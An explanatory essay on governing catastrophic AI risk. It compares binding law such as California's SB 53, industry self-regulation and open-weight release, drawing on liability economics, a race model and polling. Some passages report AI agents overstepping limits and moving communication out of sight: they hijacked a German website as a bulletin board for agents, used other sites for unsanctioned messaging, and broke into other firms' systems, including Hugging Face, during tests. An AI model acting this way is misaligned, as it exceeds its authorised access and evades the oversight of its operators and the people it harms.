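# Governments, companies and open-source developers: who should manage catastrophic AI risk

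## The risks in dispute and the three approaches to them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can write software, carry out long tasks and answer expert questions in biology could also contribute to a disaster. Governments, AI companies and open-source developers disagree about who should prevent one. One camp wants binding law. Another trusts the companies that build the strongest models to write and enforce their own rules. A third wants developers to publish models for anyone to use, and society to strengthen its defences broadly instead of relying on a few gatekeepers. The argument is especially unsettled in the United States. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that states were still writing their own laws in December 2026 because Congress had passed no comprehensive one.

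### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This definition is too vague for a court, so legislators instead use the amount of computing that went into training, which they can measure. California did this in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States.

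The full text of California's SB 53, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The count includes any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

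The 10²⁶ figure is a convention, and other legislators have chosen different thresholds. A bill now before the House of Representatives uses 10²⁵, a tenth as much. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and they required the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year.

"Catastrophic risk" has a definition with figures as well. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. A bad train crash would reach the first figure. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

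- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Harm does not count if the model only provides information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere. This exception reflects what researchers call marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with the internet, existing software and other models. The clause on expert help covers only the four kinds of weapon, and the clause on cyberattacks covers only a model acting without real oversight, so a criminal who directs a model through a cyberattack step by step appears to fall outside both.

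### Three dangers

Weapons uplift is the increase in someone's ability to make a biological, chemical or cyber weapon from using an AI model. Suppose a man with some college biology is trying to grow a pathogen, but his cultures keep dying and his textbook doesn't explain why. A model gives him uplift if it can read his notes and identify the step that went wrong, but not if it only repeats the textbook. The same measure works for software. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a Chinese government-affiliated institute tested fifteen code-writing models in 2025 and rated two of them high risk, one of its concerns was how often non-professionals succeeded in producing complete attack code.

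Mass fear can mean widespread public fear caused by an attack that uses AI, or fear of AI itself. For example, if intruders used a model to tamper with one city's water plant, people in ten other cities might stop drinking tap water even if nobody died. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans in a September 2026 poll thought AI was developing "too fast", which shows unease rather than panic. SB 53's definition excludes both kinds of fear because it counts only deaths, injuries and property damage.

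Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its authorised scope, in ways its operators did not intend and may not be able to stop. In spring 2026 some of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. The harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The worry is that a more capable system could behave the same way with access to something more important.

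### Open weights and open source

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A company that keeps the weights private runs the model on its own servers, where it can monitor requests, refuse some of them and block users. When a company publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a private copy and retrain it, including to stop it refusing requests, and the company cannot recall the copies.

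Open source is a stricter standard than publishing a model's weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a version for AI that requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Developers must therefore release the weights, the code that trained and runs the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama models don't meet this standard. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Meta published the weights but kept the training data private, though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the approach open source. The difference matters less than it might seem for weapons uplift and loss of control, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model. The code and data information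 mostly help outsiders work out why the model behaves as it does.

### The three approaches

Supporters of state action want rules that a company cannot drop when they become inconvenient, and a public body that can punish companies for breaking them. Senator Elizabeth Warren made the basic argument in December 2026, when she told reporters that technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves. Her allies differ widely on what the law should contain. SB 53 mainly obliges large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. Some members of Congress would add federal safety standards and continuous independent testing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further. Their bills would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across most fields, according to *Democrat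 calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The House version would also halt advanced development until the department had staff and rules in place.

Self-regulation means that companies write their own rules, alone or together, and face no legal penalty for breaking them. They usually do this through a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a company promises to apply. In September 2026, six companies signed a joint version, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Supporters of self-regulation argue that engineers can revise a policy far faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and that heavy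 regulation would slow American companies but not their foreign rivals.

Advocates of open release worry that a handful of companies, or a government, will control a technology that everybody depends on. If the weights are public, outside researchers can look for flaws, small firms can build on the model, and defenders have the same tools as attackers. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that open-source AI was the "world's best shot" at spreading economic opportunity and security (quoted in Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*). On this view, safety comes from broad defence close to where the harm would happen, with software makers fixing weaknesses before attackers find them and laboratories that sell genetic material checking who is ordering what.

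### Two questions, and why positions mix

Binding law and self-regulation are rival answers to the question of who sets and enforces the rules. Open release is an answer to a separate question, who may hold the model, so a person can combine almost any position on one question with almost any position on the other. SB 53, for example, defines "deploying" a model as making it available to others for purposes that include modification and copying, which covers offering a download as well as a chatbot. A developer that publishes the weights of a large enough model therefore still has duties under the law.

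The questions affect each other. A government can determine who holds a model by forbidding its release. Once a developer has published the weights, neither the developer nor a regulator can easily apply a new rule to existing copies.

This is why many of the people and firms in the dispute hold mixed positions. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and incident reporting. Twenty days later it signed the voluntary Accord. A company can consistently want a law and accept a voluntary commitment in the meantime, though it may also prefer one regulator over another. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants a single national standard to replace differing state ones. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but, as Keith reported,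 opposes a proposed three-year limit on state laws because "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

Open-weight developers also combine positions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which publishes the weights of its Intern models, released a risk management framework in July 2025 with the social enterprise Concordia AI. The framework has "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can stop further development or public release. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer known for open weights, was among seventeen companies that signed safety commitments in December 2024. Zhang and colleagues add that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills but has not published the results.

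### SB 1047

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had already divided opinion within these camps in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the state would have set up a Board of Frontier Models.

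The shutdown duty was a problem for open models, because a developer can shut down a model on its own servers but not a copy on someone else's computer. Wiener narrowed the duty after open-source developers objected. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, backed the bill, as did Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI. OpenAI and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and an advocate of open release, opposed it. The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

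Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model and would have applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them. But he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a law for California alone might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

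Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and SB 53 grew out of their recommendations. The California Assembly's analysis called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". It dropped the shutdown duty, the compulsory audits and the Board of Frontier Models, but kept the 10²⁶ threshold, which Newsom had criticized.

### Chronology

- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
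- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which obliges developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.
- **29 September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day back in office.
- **1 July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, a vote recorded in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).
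- **2 August 2025:** The European Union's first duties for providers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a similar state law, and Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **July to September 2026:** OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing.
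- **2 August 2026:** The European Commission gains the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.
- **29 September 2026:** Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia sign the Accord, which is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress, in an election where more than half of voters told an exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

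## The case that governments must act

The case for binding law on frontier AI rests mostly on incentives and doesn't assume that AI companies are wicked or careless. A catastrophe would mainly hurt people who have no stake in the company behind it. Competition puts any company that is cautious alone at a disadvantage. Some remedies also need powers that only a state has. People who accept this argument still disagree about how much a government should do. Some would only make companies publish their safety plans, while others would have the state take charge of AI development.

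### Harm to outsiders

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Factory smoke is the usual example, because the owner and customers benefit while the neighbours breathe polluted air. An AI company likewise collects the fees for its model, but if someone uses the model to start an epidemic, nearly all the victims will be people with no connection to the company. Courts can make the company pay part of the cost by awarding damages, but they can't take more than the company has, because its shareholders have limited liability and can lose only what they invested.

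In a hypothetical example, a firm worth $100 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm.

- Society's expected loss is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year.
- The firm's expected loss is 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million a year, because it can't lose more than everything it has.

Suppose a safeguard that costs $300 million a year would remove the risk completely. On net, society would gain $700 million a year, but the firm's owners would lose $200 million. The owners therefore have no financial reason to buy the safeguard, even if they know the odds exactly and expect a court to take every dollar they have.

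The result depends on the firm's size. At the same odds, a firm worth more than $300 billion would have enough to lose that it would pay for the safeguard voluntarily. At least one AI company may have passed that point. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal group LawAI, calling Anthropic a "trillion-dollar company". Limited liability is therefore a weaker argument against the largest developers than the example suggests, at least for harms of around $1 trillion. A $10 trillion harm would still exceed what such a firm could lose, and a small developer whose model is nearly as dangerous as the leaders' models could lose only a small fraction of the harm it might cause.

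### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell proposed four tests for deciding when a society should rely on lawsuits after an accident and when it should set safety rules beforehand.

One test for choosing between lawsuits and regulation is who knows more about the risk. If the company knows better than a regulator how likely an accident is and what prevention would cost, lawsuits have the advantage, because they leave the decision with the company and make it pay damages for a bad one. This test may well favour AI companies, which hold the training records and employ most of the people who understand them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes much of this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay that credits the economist Friedrich Hayek with the point that regulators often lack the information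 to make complicated trade-offs well.

Companies' knowledge advantage over governments is smaller than it looks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that dangerous capabilities can arise in a model unpredictably and go undetected, so the developer may not know about them either. Governments also have some of the relevant knowledge. For example, an intelligence agency may know which groups are looking for a pathogen, which a company usually does not know.

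Rules also have an advantage over lawsuits when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, because the threat of being sued then deters it too little, as in the invented example. Insurance would help only if an insurer were willing to cover a trillion-dollar loss.

Shavell also asked how likely the company is to escape a lawsuit. If a man grows a pathogen with help from two chatbots, a downloaded model and a textbook, investigators might never work out which of them made the difference. Even if they did, the developer might be abroad or out of business. The difficulty of suing favours rules for weapons risks. It matters less when a company's own AI agents break into another firm's servers, because both firms keep logs and the victim knows whom to sue.

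The last test, administrative cost, usually favours liability, because lawsuits cost almost nothing in years when nothing goes wrong, while a regulator needs a budget every year. Frontier AI is a partial exception because it has so few firms to watch. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten.

For frontier AI, the ability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit fairly clearly favour rules, knowledge partly favours liability, and cost doesn't settle much. Shavell thought that societies should often use both rules and liability, and Amodei now agrees. In his November essay, as quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks for regulation on top of existing liability and says that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from liability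 for carelessness. If compliance were a complete defence, a company that knew of a danger the rules didn't cover would have no legal reason to fix it.

### Why competition punishes caution

The firm in the example has had no rivals so far. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

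Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will do no harm if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's victory as much as a disaster.

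Suppose first that all teams can see each other's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Its payoff is about s − Δ if it goes just low enough to overtake, and s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is better whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/e (or full safety, if Δ/e is above 1). With enmity e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader picks s = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can be completely safe.

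Now suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. If μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams would each choose one half, and three teams would each choose one third. If two teams can instead see each other's capability, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. Knowing who is ahead makes this race more dangerous, which surprised the researchers who built the model.

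These results depend on the strong assumptions that the first team to finish takes everything, every bit of safety slows a team by the same amount, and no customer avoids an unsafe product. In the model, teams also can't sign an agreement or learn from a small accident before a large one. If skill counts for much more than corner-cutting (a high μ), leads tend to be longer and teams can be safer without being overtaken. If enmity is low, they have little reason to skimp. The numbers therefore don't estimate the actual probability of a disaster in 2026, but the model does show how a law could help. If every team must meet a minimum safety level, the second team can't overtake by going below it, and the leader no longer has to cut its own safety in anticipation. A minimum that binds only some teams is less effective, which is why foreign competitors matter so much to this argument.

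The model also implies, awkwardly for disclosure laws, that requiring companies to publish how capable their AI systems are could intensify a race. Requiring them to prove what safeguards they have should not have this effect. In practice, a requirement to publish capabilities would probably intensify the race only slightly, since companies already advertise their test scores.

People inside the industry describe the pressure in similar terms. On 28 July 2026, employees at frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its 1,134 signatories at launch included Amodei and came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By the next day it had more than 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

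The signatories of the open letter reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* were worried about AI that speeds up the development of better AI. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the request and likewise placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

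Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The comparison may be too bleak, because in the race model a team with a comfortable lead can be somewhat cautious. Anthropic, one of the leading companies, has since moved the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei denied that a security incident had caused the delay.

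So a company can slow down alone, but six weeks is a short time, and a company that isn't leading might not risk even that. Amodei himself doesn't think such steps are enough. InfoCom reports his view that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments can put the public at risk.

### What only a state can do

A state can compel disclosure. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Business Times, that OpenAI officials had known about the hijacked German website for weeks without disclosing it, and that the company's agents had used more than ten websites for unsanctioned communication. A journalist found this out, but journalists can't be relied on to uncover every such case. Anderljung and colleagues propose reporting duties, monitoring and legal protection for whistleblowers to give regulators a steadier supply of information.

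Governments also hold secrets that testers need for some safety tests. To judge whether a model gives useful advice on building a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know the right answer, and much of it is classified. A government laboratory can run the test and tell the company only whether the model passed.

The state's most obvious power is punishment. Customers can leave a company and insurers can raise its premiums, but only a public authority can force it to pay a fine or withdraw a product. States can also negotiate with each other, which the employees' letter treats as necessary because countries face the same pressure as companies.

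Governments could also exempt safety agreements between AI companies from competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products because such agreements usually serve to raise prices. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some kinds of coordination between AI companies would be legally difficult and would need government support.

None of this shows that a government will use its powers. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei published the essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Even some legislators have turned to the companies in the meantime. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws urged the leading laboratories to work together, and wrote that coordinated efforts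 to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe. They evidently did not think their own laws would be enough.

### Transparency duties

The lightest form of regulation leaves every decision about training and release to the company but requires it to disclose how it makes those decisions. California's SB 53 is mostly a law of this kind. Anthropic supported it, along with New York's RAISE Act and a later Illinois law, SB 315. Amodei reasoned that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say exactly what form the risks would take, so it was sensible to first collect evidence that legislators could later use to write narrower rules.

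A regulator can enforce a transparency duty without deciding how safe a model must be. But because the duty sets no safety standard, it can't stop a company from publishing an alarming test result and releasing the model anyway. It works only if publicity, investors or a later lawsuit pressure companies to act on such results.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan, in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, are more concerned with what a law regulates than with how strict it is. They would regulate frontier AI companies as a whole, much as states regulate banks and insurers, instead of particular models or uses.

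Ball and Ramakrishnan object mainly to thresholds based on training computation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers by working through a problem at length first. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet they think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Counting a model's training operations is also hard. A lawyer would have to decide, for example, whether to include the computation that produced artificial training data, or a training run that failed and was restarted. States could answer these questions differently, and companies could arrange their work to stay just under the threshold.

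Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest triggering regulation by a measure such as a company's yearly spending on AI research, which is easier to audit. Regulators could then examine matters that aren't specific to one model, including how a firm protects its research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. They deliberately leave open how demanding the duties should be. Their trigger wouldn't cover a cheap model from a small company, however dangerous the model is.

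OpenAI prefers a different trigger. In September, it asked Congress for rules that depend on what models can do rather than on company size, as NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported. It said the rules should cover only the handful of firms with the most powerful models and should not restrict open models. A capability trigger directly addresses the danger, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can write such a trigger yet, because researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them.

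Anthropic's June 2026 proposal combines the approaches. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a rule for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The government would review the criteria every year and gradually move towards capability tests.

### Approval before release

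A stricter law would forbid a company to release a model until someone outside the company had cleared it. Anderljung and colleagues raised licensing as an option in 2023, in a paper with contributors from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though according to a note in the paper, not every author endorsed every claim. They called industry self-regulation an important first step that would probably not be enough. They wanted government to help set standards, see what developers were doing and make them comply. To enforce compliance, government could give a supervisor the power to punish developers, or require a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps even to develop one. A risky model might still be deployed with extra safeguards.

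By June 2026 Amodei had moved from advocating transparency to advocating something close to this. He compared AI models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds, with protections against political favouritism. A government agency could do the testing or license private firms to do it.

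His September essay went beyond individual releases to the speed of the whole field, for two reasons. AI had begun to help build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help.
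3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. Amodei now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use the time well, though he was not proposing a halt. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Because laws take time, companies should also set standards together while governments act, he wrote in a passage of the essay quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

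On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into an outline for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. InfoCom describes the proposals in more detail. The risk assessments would cover training and use inside the company as well as public release, which makes sense if an agent can escape during a test or a thief can copy the weights before launch. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a shorter wait of 14 days itself. The state could also block training or deployment when a model's abilities crossed a limit without a matching improvement in safeguards.

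Critics object for different reasons. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI told reporters that the waiting periods were "too fast" and would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, doubt that anyone can reliably judge a model's future dangers case by case. If they are right, an approval system would officially clear models that nobody understands.

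Bullock liked the essay but not the company's record. He said that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophe was imminent. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race invites the worst outcomes, but he points out that Anthropic is winning that race, and he doesn't want its chief executive to set the pace. These are reasons to distrust Anthropic, but hardly reasons to reject a law that would bind it too.

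OpenAI's September request to Congress included a similar checkpoint. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the company's demands. A gate would be stronger if a failed test prevented a release than if it only delayed one.

### State control of development

The strongest proposals would let the state decide who may build advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They treat advanced AI as a matter of national security, somewhat like nuclear material. Under their nonproliferation plan, governments would track advanced AI chips, stop chip smuggling, protect model weights from theft, and make sure developers build in safeguards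 against terrorist use.

This would give the state control over the ingredients while private companies kept doing the work. Hendrycks and his co-authors warned against a government crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because they expected rival states to respond with sabotage or worse. A congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, had recommended such a programme in November 2024. The recommended programme aimed to reach advanced AI first, so state control would not necessarily mean more caution.

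Sanders and Casar want control for the opposite purpose, and their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act includes a pause in advanced AI development. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would develop advanced AI first. But he wrote in June that the strongest systems might one day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and that stricter measures might then be necessary. He and Sanders seem to disagree partly about when such measures are needed.

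### The objection that rules come too early

A government that writes rules before it understands a technology may require the wrong things, but if it waits, the technology may become too widespread to control. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge. The case of o1-mini shows how quickly a rule that looks reasonable can go wrong.

Amodei takes the objection seriously because his own company has run into it. He says that under a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the compliance effort can easily go to items that turn out to matter little, while some of the largest risks aren't on the list. Anthropic can rewrite its own policy when this happens, but a legislature would find it much harder to rewrite a law. In 2024 he used this argument to explain his mixed feelings about SB 1047. He now replies that models have become able to find serious weaknesses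 in important software, so legislators no longer have to guess about that danger. This reply works well for cyberattacks but less well for biological weapons, where he says only that the risk "may soon follow".

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that research might take decades to produce mature standards, so companies should release rough ones early and keep improving them, as they do with their products. He wants critics to complain less about missing rigour and to ask how often a company revises its standards and whether it settles the questions it left open. He wants policymakers to encourage this approach rather than impose detailed rules or wait. This is good advice for a company, but it supports legislation only if the law lets officials change the technical details without returning to the legislature. Anderljung and colleagues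 ask for standards that can change quickly for this reason, and Anthropic's yearly review of thresholds has the same purpose.

OpenAI's policy statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), calls for "meaningful action over policy perfection". This position has some merit, because a legislature can eventually repeal a bad rule, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it has been released.

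Still, a vague definition can make a law unworkable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed framework, points out that its provisions on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which the framework never defines. Experts also don't agree on how to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself. The critique cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. A transparency requirement can work for a while with a vague definition, because a company that reports too much does little harm, but a power to block models probably can't, because the first company prevented from releasing one will ask a judge what "severe" means.

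## Public fear as a reason for government action

The arguments from incentives don't depend on public worry about AI, but many people do worry, and politicians who want binding rules now point to that. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presents the poll result alongside Senator Chris Van Hollen's call for mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime.

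Appeals to public fear tend to mix three arguments, each of which needs different evidence. The first is that fear is part of the damage an attack does. The second is that frightened voters are demanding government action. The third is that fear will lead to panic and crude bans if nobody acts.

### Fear as part of the damage

Terrorists want to frighten many more people than they can kill, and the fear itself does harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 more road deaths in the following year. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that public fear is a real harm even when people misjudge the danger, and that a government should reduce it whenever doing so would do more good than harm.

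Suppose repairs to the tampered water plant cost $200 million, and frightened people in other cities change their habits, which costs another $1.8 billion. If the chance of such an attack is 1% a year, the expected loss is $20 million a year with the fear included and $2 million without it. A government that counts fear could therefore justify spending ten times as much on prevention. SB 53 does not cover losses caused by fear, so this attack would fall below its damage threshold.

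The 1% probability in this example has to be based on something other than public fear, because people can be just as frightened of an attack with odds of one in a million. This argument is a reason to consider a known risk more serious, but it can't show that the risk exists.

### Fear as a democratic demand

People who would suffer from a disaster should have a say in how much risk a company may take, even if they can't calculate the odds. They may reasonably refuse a small risk that mainly benefits somebody else. On this view, a legitimate government owes frightened citizens an answer, though it may answer by explaining why it won't do what they ask.

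This argument depends on what people want, which polls measure only roughly. People may also want AI rules for reasons other than fear, which is awkward for anyone who bases a catastrophe law on public fear. When the research firm Engagious (2026) tested messages about AI, respondents supported six policies, including an emergency "kill switch" and stronger export controls on AI chips, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

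### Fear as a warning of something worse

The argument that unanswered fear leads to panic, violence or crude bans is a prediction. The American magazine The Argument reported a discussion of its polling in which Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make voters care much more about AI. Opinion can change quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real, and legislators then act quickly too. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly widened police surveillance powers, 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. A legislature that had already debated AI rules would at least have a considered draft ready.

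There isn't much evidence of panic so far. In a September 2026 poll by Opinium, almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings about its dangers. Most of them had only cut down, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that one in five Britons did expect AI to cause civil unrest, though through its economic effects.

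Early regulation does not always prevent violence. In spring 2020 arsonists in Britain set fire to dozens of phone masts after a false rumour linked 5G signals to Covid-19. Stricter limits on the signals would probably have made the rumour more believable. People need good information more than regulation when a fear is baseless.

### How many people fear catastrophe

Poll results on public fear of AI depend heavily on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In a poll for Politico between 13 and 15 September, the firm Public First asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% chose "almost certain", 20% a significant risk and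 26% a moderate one. The 63% in the Common Dreams headline is the sum of these three figures, but somebody who chooses "moderate risk" might not be afraid at all.

Far fewer people single out AI when a question makes them compare dangers. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 55% chose nuclear war. Across the Western countries where YouGov asked about this, only 9% to 16% chose robots or AI. The two kinds of answer are compatible, since a person can be "very concerned" about AI causing extinction because the outcome would be terrible, yet think several other causes are more likely.

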